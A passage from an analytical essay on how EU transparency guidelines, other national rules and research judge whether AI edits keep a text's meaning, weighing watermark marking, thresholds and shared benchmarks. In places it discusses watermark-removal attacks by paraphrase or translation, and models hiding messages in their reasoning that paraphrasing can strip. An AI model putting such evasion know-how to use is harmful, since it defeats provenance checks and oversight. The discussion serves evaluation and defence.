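| New notice announcing 12 June | Yes | Yes | Mark | Mark | Mark |

The strict reading is the natural one in ordinary English, since a person who doesn't eat meat or fish eats neither. The Commission's explanation also supports it, calling an alteration substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input data or its semantics. Yet the Commission also lists AI translation as exempt, although a translation replaces nearly every word. Exempting edits that preserve either the data or its meaning would explain that result, but would also exempt the edit that drops "not", which nobody can have intended. Only the third reading gives a sensible answer in all four rows, but it makes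 the words "input data" almost redundant.

The Commission may instead regard translation as standard editing. Its guidelines give a single list of exempt edits for both exceptions, without indicating which exception covers each edit. That reading also has a problem, because a translator writes new sentences and standard editing is supposed to generate no new content.

Read literally, the alteration exception also requires the text to come from a deployer, which the Act defines as someone who uses an AI system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. A shopkeeper who pastes in a letter to a supplier is therefore a deployer, but someone who pastes in a letter to a friend is not. It's hard to see why only the letter to the friend should need a mark. The editing exception has no such limit and would cover most corrections to either letter.

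### Meaning, style or intent

Under both exceptions, the Commission asks whether a change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". An edit that materially changes any of these goes beyond standard editing. Whether an alteration is substantial also depends on the format and type of medium, and is judged case by case. The guidelines contain no formula, similarity threshold or maximum share of changed words.

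There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit. A rule that exempted any edit to less than 5 percent of the words would exempt deleting "not" from a long letter, which could reverse the meaning of a sentence, but might require a mark on a text that only had its many spelling mistakes corrected. Frias found that embedding thresholds have the same weakness. Without a numerical limit, though, two careful providers can reach opposite conclusions about the same edit.

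Two authorities can also judge the same edit differently. The European Commission leaves most enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, but its own AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A model developer's chatbot and another company's editing tool built on the same model may therefore fall under different authorities, even if they make the same changes to a letter.

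The Commission's test is closest to "same style and intent", the most demanding of the five senses of "the same meaning". For example, the cheerful version of the notice, "Sorry, folks, the clinic's staying shut till 4 May at the earliest!", keeps the facts but changes the style. Under the general test, it needs a mark if the change of style is material.

The Commission's examples are less clear, because neither of its lists covers the cheerful version of the notice. The exempt list includes polishing that doesn't change the "substance, meaning, style or messaging" of a text, but the cheerful version has a different style. The list of changes that need a mark includes paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning", which the cheerful version doesn't do because its meaning is the same.

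Law firms have filled this gap differently. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* describes paraphrases as needing a mark if they change "meaning, style or structure", where the Commission wrote "and" instead of "or". Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update European Commission adopts guidelines on Article 50* describes exempt editing as leaving substance or meaning unchanged, and doesn't mention style. A provider would therefore mark the cheerful notice under William Fry's reading but not under Stephenson Harwood's.

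The first result is probably right, even though it misquotes the example. The general test uses "or", and the paraphrase that changes everything at once is best read as a clear case, not the minimum. The Court of Justice of the EU could still decide otherwise, because only it can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission exempts "minor stylistic polishing", but only if it doesn't change the style. This makes sense only if some stylistic edits are too small to change the style of the text as a whole. Replacing "utilise" with "use" once is presumably such an edit. But 200 such replacements may turn a pompous report into a plain one, even though no single replacement would change the report's style on its own.

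Intent is even harder for software to assess, because it has only the text. An editing program that shortened Grice's wordy description of Miss X's singing to "sang" would make it more readable but remove the insult. The reviewer would notice the loss at once, but a program could easily misclassify the long version as clumsy writing.

### The same test with different answers

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* for consultation in May 2026. The final text, published on 20 July, reversed the draft's classification of several edits.

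| Edit | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minor stylistic polishing | Not listed | Exempt |
| Translating text | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarising text | Mark | Mark |
| Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning | Not listed | Mark |
| Transcribing a conversation | Not listed | Exempt |
| Blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Removing or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
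| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Altering a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

The general test hardly changed between May and July. Both versions refer to "meaning, style or intent", describe standard editing in nearly the same words and call for a case-specific assessment. But the Commission listed translation as a semantic change in May and as an edit that needs no mark in July. The section on exceptions gives no reason for the change. Evidently the test alone doesn't determine which edits need a mark, and providers will rely mainly on the examples.

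The July answer is defensible. If a journalist writes an article in English and has software translate it into French, the facts, the argument and the order of the points are still the journalist's. Marking the French version as AI-generated or manipulated might lead readers to doubt reporting that a person did. Le and colleagues' tests also showed that a translation leaves little room for a watermark.

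However, a machine chose every French word, and a French reader can't easily tell a faithful sentence from a mistranslated one. Knowing that a machine translated the article would help a reader work out whether a strange claim came from the journalist or the software.

The exemption also leaves a gap. Suppose one company's model writes a watermarked press release in English, and another company's system translates it into French, which removes the watermark. The two exceptions are not limited to text that a person wrote, so the second company can treat its translation as exempt. The French press release then carries no mark, even though AI wrote it entirely. The Commission requires marks to be robust, but its list of exempt edits includes translation, which removes the mark in this case.

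Eye-Able, which sells accessibility software for websites, claims the exemption for a "meaning-preserving translation". The Commission's list includes AI-generated translations of text without requiring that they preserve meaning. So if the software translates "will not reopen before 4 May" into the French for "will reopen before 4 May", the task is on the exempt list but the result fails the general test.

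Exempting the whole category is easier to apply, because a provider knows the task before the model starts writing but can find an error only by checking the result. However, the rule can then exempt a text whose meaning has changed completely. The general test would exclude that text, but a provider would have to check every translation with a measure that can detect a missing "not".

### Summaries and simplified text

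Both versions of the guidelines required summaries to be marked. A good summary follows from the original and adds nothing false, so the Commission evidently treats omission as a change of meaning. This fits the "same stated facts" sense of keeping meaning.

The line between summarizing and ordinary shortening is still unclear. A user who asks for a summary of the longer clinic notice, which includes details about the heating and the pharmacy, may get "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May", which needs a mark. A user who asks the program to cut unnecessary words may get the same sentence and call it polishing. Identical outputs should have the same status, and the omission of the pharmacy details suggests that both go beyond polishing.

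A third user might ask the program to quote the part of the notice that gives the date. The Commission excludes output that merely reproduces existing content, and mentions systems for internal analysis that extract data without summarising it, so the same words might need no mark. Comparing the input with the output can't distinguish this case from the other two, because they differ in what the user asked for and how the system will present the answer.

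Simplification for people who have difficulty reading is another case that the lists don't settle. A program might turn the longer notice into this: "The clinic is closed. It will not open before 4 May. Workers are fixing the heating. The pharmacy next door can give you your repeat prescription." This version keeps nearly every fact, although "closed" is now explicit, and changes the style throughout. The Commission counts adapting a text to accessibility requirements as standard editing, but also says that structural changes affecting style go beyond it, so a provider could defend either classification. The accessibility argument seems stronger when the simplified version keeps all the facts than when it drops conditions to shorten the sentences.

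### Which text applies

Some published summaries still mix the two versions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, dated 14 August, cites the July guidelines but lists translations and face blurring as not exempt, which matches the May draft. It lists conversion between black and white and colour as both exempt and not exempt. The official July text exempts all three edits. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) correctly states that translations no longer need a mark but summaries and substantive rewrites still do.

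In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved only the content of the guidelines, so headlines about adoption in July were premature. The Commission planned to adopt the guidelines formally once all the language versions were ready, and stated that they would apply only from then.

On its download page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission now describes them as adopted. The page offers them in every official EU language except Romanian and was last updated on 5 November 2026. Formal adoption may have taken place that day, but the page gives no separate date for it. Adoption made little practical difference, because the Act itself already applied.

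### Reasoning and public-interest text

Only the final guidelines explicitly exclude an AI agent's reasoning from the marking duty. The May draft excluded an agent's web requests and browser actions but didn't mention its reasoning. The July text adds "reasoning and chain of thought" as examples of intermediate steps.

The guidelines don't specify whether a model's chain of thought must be marked when a product shows it, or a summary of it, to users. The displayed reasoning is an intermediate step, but it is also text that a person reads, and the Commission requires marks on agents' output that people can perceive as text.

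Article 50(4) imposes a separate duty on deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must visibly disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty has no exception for edits that keep the meaning.

Oddly, the publisher of a translation may therefore have to label it even though the software's provider doesn't have to mark it. The Commission's examples of text that benefits from the review exception include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article that a person has reviewed. That example would be unnecessary if translation never counted as generating or manipulating text. A health authority that uses software to translate a notice about a clinic closure into French, and publishes the translation without anyone reading it, may well have to label it.

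The review has to deal with substance and at least check the facts, so correcting only the spelling isn't enough. The Commission also says that the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor approves the text, even though the editor remains responsible for the publication. A newspaper that uses AI to polish an approved text therefore has to judge whether the polish changed anything of substance, as the provider must under Article 50(2).

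### Where other rules draw the line

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic synthetic audio and visual content. The amendment exempts routine or good-faith editing, such as noise reduction and colour adjustment, if it doesn't materially alter, distort or misrepresent the material's "substance, context, or meaning". This list includes context but not style or intent. An editor could mislead viewers by cutting the question that came before an interview clip, even if every word in the clip stayed the same. The rules also exempt using software for translation or accessibility if it doesn't alter a material part of the content.

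Assembly Bill 2355, a 2024 Californian law on political advertising, instead bases its test on how the audience understands the material. The law covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or substantially altered. An alteration counts if it would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the material than the unaltered version would. This is the easiest of these tests to turn into an experiment, because researchers can show each version to a different group of people and compare what they believe afterwards. It is also lenient, because a changed date might leave the overall understanding of a long message intact.

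China's rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label where certain AI services could confuse or mislead the public. A general clause covers any service that can generate or "significantly" alter information. But the provision on services that generate or edit text in imitation of a person, such as writing assistants, doesn't include the word "significantly". Read literally, the rules could require a label for an AI copy-editor's change that the EU exempts, if that change might mislead the public.

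The technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) lets software attach a signed history to a file, recording each step in the file's production. The standard distinguishes editorial changes from non-editorial ones, such as converting a file to another format. The history can record both kinds, so readers can decide for themselves which changes matter. This avoids some of the difficulty of a yes-or-no rule, but the history stays with the file when someone copies text out of it.

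Similarly, the academic publisher Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing". It defines this as improving human-written text for readability and style and correcting errors of grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The software may change wording but may not do generative editorial work. Authors must agree that the edited text reflects their original work.

| Rule | Material covered | What an exempt edit must leave intact |
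|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 50(2) | Text, images, audio, video | Meaning, style and intent |
| India's 2026 amendment | Audio and visual material | Substance, context and meaning |
| California's political advertising law | Images, audio, video | A reasonable person's basic understanding |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Text, images, audio, video | Under the general clause, the information, apart from insignificant changes |
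| Springer Nature's policy | Manuscripts | The author's original work, in the author's judgement |

Springer Nature's and the Commission's rules differ most over style. Springer Nature accepts the use of a tool to change an article's style and make it more readable, while the Commission accepts only small changes of style. Springer Nature can also rely on the author to judge whether an edit kept the meaning, because the author knows what the original was meant to say. An AI provider has to judge edits to letters written by strangers. It could ask users whether each edit kept their meaning, but users who want unmarked text have a reason to say yes.

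### Measuring how much an editor changed

Researchers have tried to measure what these rules leave to judgement. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) used similarity measures to score how much AI editing had changed texts written by people, and compared the scores with human judgements. They then trained a model to predict the score from the edited version alone, for cases where the original is unavailable.

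The resulting program sorted texts as human-written, AI-written or mixed with an F1 score of 90.4 percent. This can help a teacher or publisher tell whether a writer used AI to fix a few sentences or to produce the whole essay. An ordinary AI detector usually gives the same answer in both cases. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, found that detectors often flagged minimally polished text as AI-generated and struggled to tell light polishing from heavy.

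As the missing "not" shows, a small edit can greatly change the meaning of a text. EditLens comes closer to measuring how much of the "input data" has changed than whether its "semantics" have. Its score might help to enforce a rule about the extent of AI involvement, but a provider who relied on it to find exempt edits would wrongly include the short edits that change the meaning most.

A provider is better placed to check an edit than a user of EditLens, because the provider's system has both the original and the edited version. Software can list every changed word, check whether any name, number or negation is among them, and test whether each version follows from the other. These checks are most practical for light edits, which have few changes to examine. They don't measure style, which the Commission also wants unchanged.

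Telling a model to leave the meaning alone isn't a reliable substitute for such checks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) had language models revise student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar. If this is typical, a request to "fix the grammar" doesn't guarantee that the response qualifies as standard editing.

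The result needs careful interpretation because a statistically "significant" change may not be "substantial" in law. If a model weakens one claim in every essay, a large enough sample will detect the consistent shift. Whether a regulator would call any one of those essays substantially altered depends on which claim the model weakened. Someone has to read the changes to decide that, because an average over many essays can't distinguish a harmless "may" from one that turns a finding into a guess.

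### When polished text carries a mark

A provider can also avoid having to judge whether an edit changed the meaning by marking all output. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that a detector may find Claude's mark on human-written text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, so an American press officer who asks Claude to proofread a press release could also get a marked document.

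Article 50(2) removes the duty to mark exempt edits but doesn't forbid marking them. However, the Commission expects marking to be reliable, meaning that it accurately distinguishes AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. The Commission counts a text as manipulated only if the changes go beyond the exceptions. So if Claude corrects the commas in a letter, a mark on the letter accurately records that Claude processed the text, but it is arguably a false positive under the Act.

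How often this happens depends less on meaning than on length. When a model proofreads, it copies most words and has no real choice about them, so they carry almost no watermark. Suppose that it has a real choice for a share c of the T tokens, that a share g of those chosen tokens come out green, and that all the others are green at the chance rate γ. For a simple green-list watermark, the expected z-score is

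z = c(g − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25 and an illustrative g of 0.70, the expected score reaches the usual threshold of 4 at these values:

| Length of the text | Share of tokens the model must have chosen |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 27% |
| 1,000 tokens | 12% |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.8% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.2% |

Claude's watermark works differently, so the exact figures don't apply to it, but evidence accumulates over a long text in the same way. A detector with these settings could miss a short letter after the model had rewritten a fifth of it, and flag a whole book after light copy-editing. Correcting "comittee" adds little evidence because there is only one right spelling, but a clumsy phrase can be replaced in several ways, so replacing it adds more.

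Orrick notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking doesn't require a watermark on texts under 200 tokens. A polished clinic notice that short would therefore need no watermark under the code, even if the polishing changed the date.

A provider could switch the watermark off whenever a user asks for proofreading. But the model has to choose its words before anyone can compare the result with the original, and Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest it may change more than the user asked for. Users could also exploit the setting, for example by pasting in two lines of notes and asking the model to "correct" them into an article.

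A provider could also produce the edit without a watermark, compare it with the input, and run the edit again with the watermark if the changes are substantial. This roughly doubles the work for every heavily edited text, and the second version may differ from the first and need checking again. The Commission allows providers to add a mark after generation, but for plain text that usually means replacing some of the words, so a user who asked for corrected spelling could receive synonyms inserted only to carry the mark.

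Marking everything is cheaper and harder to abuse, but it harms people whose own writing now tests positive. How much it harms them depends on who can run the detector and how the result is worded. According to Orrick, the code lets providers restrict detection for plain text to verified users such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, because text marks are less reliable. That restriction would stop a classmate from checking a student's essay, but a journalist could still check it and take "AI-generated or manipulated" to mean that a machine wrote it.

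## Whether one standard could serve all three

Watermark testers, safety researchers and companies that sell editing tools could save a lot of work by agreeing on one test of whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. The six rewrites of the clinic notice show roughly how much the three groups differ on this.

In the table, the removal study requires a rewrite to keep the stated facts, roughly as Hwang and colleagues' judge did. The safety researcher has paraphrased a model's notes, and the model must use the paraphrase to work out the earliest day a patient could visit. The EU provider wants to know whether its editing software can leave the edited text unmarked.

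| Rewrite | Removal study: meaning kept? | Paraphrase defence: notes still usable? | EU provider: exempt from marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Probably, as minor polishing |
| "Not" dropped | No | No | No |
| Date changed to 14 May | No | No | No |
| Summary of the longer notice | No, facts are missing | Yes | No |
| French translation | Yes | Yes, if the model reads French | Yes |
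| Change of tone | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The three tests give the same result for four of the six rewrites. They differ on the summary because the facts it omits don't affect the safety researcher's task, and on the cheerful version because only the EU test counts style. An attacker who turns a formal essay into chatty prose has kept the meaning by most researchers' standards, but an editing tool that does the same to a user's own essay has probably changed too much to be exempt.

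Everyone accepts that the French translation keeps the meaning, but a watermark researcher counts it as a successful attack if it loses the mark, while the European Commission counts it as an exempt edit. The EU's voluntary rules for companies that want to show they comply with Article 50 don't resolve this. In those rules, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask signatories to preserve marks in a file's metadata when their systems transform it, but plain text can't carry metadata. They also rule out tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks, but an ordinary translation service has a different purpose. Agreeing on a definition of "same meaning" would therefore not settle how to treat translation.

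### The argument for one standard

The argument needs three premises:

1. The three settings ask the same question about a rewrite.
2. Some measure tracks the answer across all the kinds of text involved.
3. One threshold on that measure keeps errors tolerable in every setting.

If one standard could serve all three uses, it would make results comparable and stop companies from switching standards to suit themselves. A company that sells both a watermarked model and an editing tool has a reason to be strict when it tests attacks, because rejecting a rewrite as unfaithful makes its watermark look stronger, but it has a reason to be lenient when it decides which edits need a mark. Under one standard, if the company ruled that a rewrite was too different to count as a successful attack, it would also have to mark any edit that changed the meaning as much.

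The three settings share some requirements, since a missing "not" or a wrong date is unacceptable in all of them. But they differ in more than strictness, so the strictest test would not suit all three. A test that required the same style would not count any watermark removal attack that changed the tone, which would make watermarks look safer than they are. Paraphrasing AI reasoning to remove hidden messages may require dropping a stated fact, such as the age that carried the message in one of Roger and Greenblatt's codes, and a standard that required every fact would reject that paraphrase.

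The second premise is more plausible. The measures that missed reversals and wrong numbers were mostly embeddings and small inference models. A leading language model of late 2026, asked to list every changed fact, would probably catch far more. But someone would still have to specify whether tone, omissions and irrelevant details count. A safety researcher and an EU provider need different definitions, so even a more accurate model would not give them a shared standard.

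### What each kind of mistake costs

The third premise depends on the cost of errors, which differs even when the texts and the measure are the same.

| Setting | Accepting a faulty rewrite | Rejecting a faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Removal study | The attack looks stronger than it is | The watermark looks stronger than it is |
| Paraphrase defence | Lost reasoning looks like a removed signal | The paraphraser has to try again |
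| Editing exemption | Text that needed a mark reaches readers without one | A person's own writing carries an AI mark |

In an invented example, a measure scores 1,000 rewrites, of which 900 are faithful and 100 faulty. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 95 percent of the faithful rewrites and 30 percent of the faulty ones. A threshold of 0.90 accepts 70 percent and 5 percent. Rejecting a faithful rewrite carries a penalty of 1 in each setting. The penalty for accepting a faulty one might be 5 for an editing company and 20 for a safety researcher, because the researcher can easily try again after a rejection, while a false conclusion about hidden reasoning would do more harm.

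| Threshold | Faithful rewrites rejected | Faulty rewrites accepted | Total cost, editing tool | Total cost, paraphrase defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45 | 30 | 45 + 5 × 30 = 195 | 45 + 20 × 30 = 645 |
| 0.90 | 270 | 5 | 270 + 5 × 5 = 295 | 270 + 20 × 5 = 370 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the harm from wrong decisions by half for the editing company and cuts it by more than 40 percent for the safety researcher. The two thresholds result in equal harm when accepting a faulty rewrite is nine times as bad as rejecting a faithful one. The ratio may well be higher for a tool that edits doctors' letters and lower for one that edits party invitations, so even the editing exemption may need more than one threshold.

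The ratio also depends on what the detector reports. Bontcheva and colleagues allow detection results to include the proportion of a text that AI generated or changed, and where the changes are. A mark harms a writer less if the result shows that the software changed only three commas. If this halved the harm of a needless mark, the editing company's ratio would rise from 5 to 10, and the higher threshold would become the better choice.

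A more accurate measure would reduce the number of errors, but the best thresholds would still differ. Suppose the score were the true probability p that a rewrite is faithful, and k the cost of accepting a faulty one. Accepting then has an expected cost of k(1 − p) and rejecting an expected cost of p, so it is better to accept when

p > k / (k + 1)

That gives a threshold of 0.83 for the editing company and 0.95 for the safety researcher. The difference would stop mattering only if nearly all of the measure's scores were close to 0 or 1.

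A removal study needs an accurate percentage more than a correct decision about each text. If all 1,000 rewrites evade the detector, the true success rate is 90 percent, but the study would report 88.5 percent with the lower threshold and 63.5 percent with the higher one. Researchers can correct for this if they know the share of faithful rewrites that the measure accepts, a, and the share of faulty ones, b:

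true share = (accepted share − b) / (a − b)

Both thresholds then give 90 percent, since (0.885 − 0.30)/0.65 and (0.635 − 0.05)/0.65 both equal 0.90. The correction works only if a and b are right for the rewrites in the study, so someone has to check a sample by hand. An editing company can't use the correction to find out which letters it wrongly left unmarked.

### The case for separate standards

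The best reason to keep the standards separate is that each should be able to change without affecting the others. The European Commission classed translation as a semantic change in May 2026 and as an exempt edit in July. If watermark researchers had tied their definition of preserved meaning to the Commission's guidelines, translation would have become a successful attack in July, and the measured robustness of many watermarks would have dropped even though the watermarks were unchanged. Likewise, if the law relied on a particular embedding score, a software update could change which letters need a mark.

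The law also changes more slowly than research. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2026) define the state of the art as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, which need not include the latest experimental research. That is fair to a provider who has to comply with the rules, but a researcher looking for weaknesses in a watermark needs the newest paraphraser and judge.

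The purposes differ too. The marking duty is meant to help people recognise AI content, so the European Commission leaves out content that no person is meant to interpret, verify or act upon. The paraphrase defence depends first on whether another model can work from the text. The duty doesn't cover a model's intermediate reasoning, so a safety team has no legal reason to adopt the Commission's test, and useful paraphrases would fail it for changing the style.

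A shared measure would also give all three fields the same blind spots. A rewriter trained to score well on it, as Huang and colleagues trained theirs on P-SP, could learn to exploit one flaw and pass in all three.

These are good reasons not to impose one verdict, but companies could still judge attacks strictly and their own edits leniently. To check for this, outsiders need to be able to compare the evidence behind the verdicts, and there are precedents for standardising evidence.

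### A combined scale for image watermarks

Research on image watermarks once had similar problems. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier evaluations, which scored detection in three ways and used between zero and three measures of image quality. It replaces these methods with a common benchmark. The benchmark runs 26 attacks on three watermarks, uses images from three collections, and sets the detector to flag only one in 1,000 unwatermarked images.

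They measured the damage to each image with eight quality measures, some comparing pixels and others estimating how people would see the picture. To put these on one scale, they took all the attacked images and found the 10th and 90th percentiles of each measure, q₁₀ and q₉₀. They set the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.9. If the scale is a straight line through these points, a value v becomes

degradation = 0.1 + 0.8 × (v − q₁₀) / (q₉₀ − q₁₀)

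where a higher number means a worse image. They then combined the measures into one score and reported how much degradation each attack needed to bring detection down to 95 percent or 70 percent.

One of the watermarks, Tree-Ring, puts its signal in the random noise from which a model generates an image. Rotating the images lowered its detection rate to 70 percent at a degradation of 0.52, and blurring them did so at 1.11. An attack that used a substitute detector, trained only on watermarked images, reached the same rate at 0.10. These figures are more informative than a success rate alone, because blurring also defeats the detector but ruins the picture. A later study, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), used a combined scale of this kind to keep rival attacks at comparable levels of damage.

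Text researchers could adopt this way of reporting without first agreeing on a single threshold. If every study published its evasion rate at several levels of lost meaning, a reader who insists on an average judge score of 4.5 and one who accepts 4 could each look up the relevant figure.

Averaging the measures is riskier for text than for images. In *WAVES*, the different quality measures ranked the attacks similarly, so combining them lost little. Measures of meaning can reverse a ranking, as they did with DIPPER and the method from Hwang and colleagues. If eight text measures were combined on the *WAVES* scale, where higher scores mean more damage, the clinic notice without "not" might score 0.9 on the one entailment test and 0.1 on the other seven, for an average of 0.2. The true paraphrase might score 0.9 on three measures of word overlap and 0.1 on the other five, for an average of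 0.4. The paraphrase would then count as twice as damaged as the notice whose meaning was reversed.

The scale is also relative. A degradation of 0.5 is typical of the images in the benchmark, and a gentler set of attacks would have given the same image a higher degradation score. The scale works for ranking attacks, but a regulator couldn't use it to define a "substantial" change. It also measures image quality, which is different from meaning. If "4 May" became "14 May" in a photograph of the clinic's door, the image would probably lose almost no quality by any of the eight measures.

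### What the Code of Practice standardises

Companies that sign the EU code must test whether their marks survive ordinary processing. For text, examples include replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles". They must also test deliberate attempts to remove, copy or modify a mark. Both kinds of test measure how accurately the detector still works, using metrics such as its error rate.

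Under the robustness requirement, signatories don't have to check whether the altered text keeps its meaning. Two providers could therefore both report that their marks survive 95 percent of paraphrases, even if one tested with a paraphraser that changed a few words and the other with one that rewrote every sentence. A provider whose mark failed could also blame the paraphraser for garbling the text, and outsiders would have no figures to check this against. Publishing a measure of how well the altered texts kept their meaning would help in both cases.

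The code's example of a translation cycle presumably means translating text into another language and back, which is a weaker attack than translating it once into French. The list of examples is open-ended, so a provider could include one-way translation, but a provider that wants good results has little reason to.

Signatories must also assess whether someone has changed a mark to misrepresent where the content came from, which arguably covers spoofing by a small edit. A mark should therefore survive a faithful paraphrase but reveal tampering, and a tester can't tell the two apart without judging whether the edit changed the meaning.

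For now, signatories choose their own tests. Bontcheva and colleagues let them use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised benchmarks emerge, in particular any that the AI Office endorses. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that companies must comply before common evaluation standards exist. The tests still have legal weight. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, and authorities may treat adherence to it as a reason to reduce a fine.

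The code is more specific about making detectors work together. At present, someone who wants to check a text has to try each company's watermark detector in turn, as CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* explains. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer at least one of the following:

- a standard way to send a query to the right detector and read the result
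- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detection service that other signatories can join
- another solution that works comparably well

None of these requires companies to use the same watermark or to agree about meaning. Bontcheva and colleagues even encourage detectors that need only a derivative of the content from which nobody can recover the meaning. Tests of meaning could work the same way, reporting results in a common format but leaving decisions about what to accept separate.

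Formal standards may take longer. When the code came out in June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that only signed metadata had established interoperability standards, and that European and international standards organisations would have to do further work. They want standards for both watermarking technology and its interfaces. The code cites a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, on access for people with disabilities. For its definition of the state of the art, the European Commission cites a 2025 request about high-risk AI systems to two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Neither the standard nor the request covers whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning.

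The code sets up a task force where signatories can share good practice, and encourages them to develop public benchmarks and reference datasets. A test of whether rewritten text keeps its meaning would fit that work, even if each field still made its own decisions.

### Sharing the evidence instead of the verdict

A set of contrast pairs would be the most useful thing to share. Each item would contain an original, a faithful rewrite and a version with one known error. Anyone could then measure how often a score ranks the faithful rewrite above the faulty one, and what fraction of each passes a given threshold. Those two pass rates are the a and b needed to correct the results of a removal study.

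The labels should describe what changed instead of calling the texts "the same" or "different". People in all three fields can accept "facts kept, tone changed" for the cheerful clinic notice, even if they disagree about what to do with it. The pairs should also follow Frias's advice on word overlap, so that a measure can't succeed by counting shared words.

A good set would be expensive. If a measure catches 90 percent of errors of some type, 100 pairs estimate that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 100 pairs for each combination, testing six types of error in letters, news articles and chains of thought would take 1,800 pairs, and covering the EU's 24 official languages would take 43,200. Starting with a few languages is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that the results hold for the rest. Some pairs would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their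 measures on the answers.

A second proposal is to report separate scores. The first three in the table cover content, including polarity (whether a text affirms or denies a claim).

| Score | Removal study | Paraphrase defence | Editing exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Must stay | Must stay if the answer depends on them | Must stay |
| Polarity | Must stay | Must stay | Must stay |
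| Quantities and dates | Must stay | Must stay | Must stay |
| Style | Ignored | Should change, to break a code | May change only slightly |
| Usefulness for a task | Optional | Must stay | Not part of the test |

A single total score would fail, and style is the clearest example. A large change of style doesn't matter to a removal study, helps a safety researcher and can make an editing tool lose its exemption. With separate scores, all three can use the same measurement and draw their own conclusions. Each of the three content scores should have a minimum, because an average could hide one reversed sentence in a long, otherwise accurate text.

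Separate scores would make inconsistent standards easier to spot. If a company rejected an attack because it changed one date, but left its own tool's edits unmarked when they also changed a date, readers could see the inconsistency in the published scores for quantities. A company could still publish only its most flattering score, so this works only if everyone publishes all five. The scores also overlap, since dropping "not" changes both the polarity and the facts.

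The cheapest proposal is to publish baselines with every score. Let U be a measure's average for unrelated texts and H its average for careful human paraphrases. The position of a rewrite with score s is then

position = (s − U) / (H − U)

This works like the rescaled BERTScore, except that 1 stands for a typical human paraphrase instead of an identical text. Suppose one measure scores a rewrite at 0.90, with U = 0.83 and H = 0.94, and another scores it at 0.60, with U = 0.10 and H = 0.75. The rewrite's positions are 0.64 and 0.77, so the lower raw score is the better result.

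The human baseline has to suit the setting. An editing tool should be compared with professional copy-editors, who change little, and a watermark-removal attack should be compared with people who reword whole passages. For long chains of mathematical reasoning, someone would first have to commission human paraphrases to serve as the baseline.

Testers should add one more baseline, the score of a copy with a single serious error. If the clinic notice without "not" scored 0.97 on the first measure, its position would be 1.27. Any threshold low enough to accept a typical human paraphrase would then also accept the notice with its meaning reversed.
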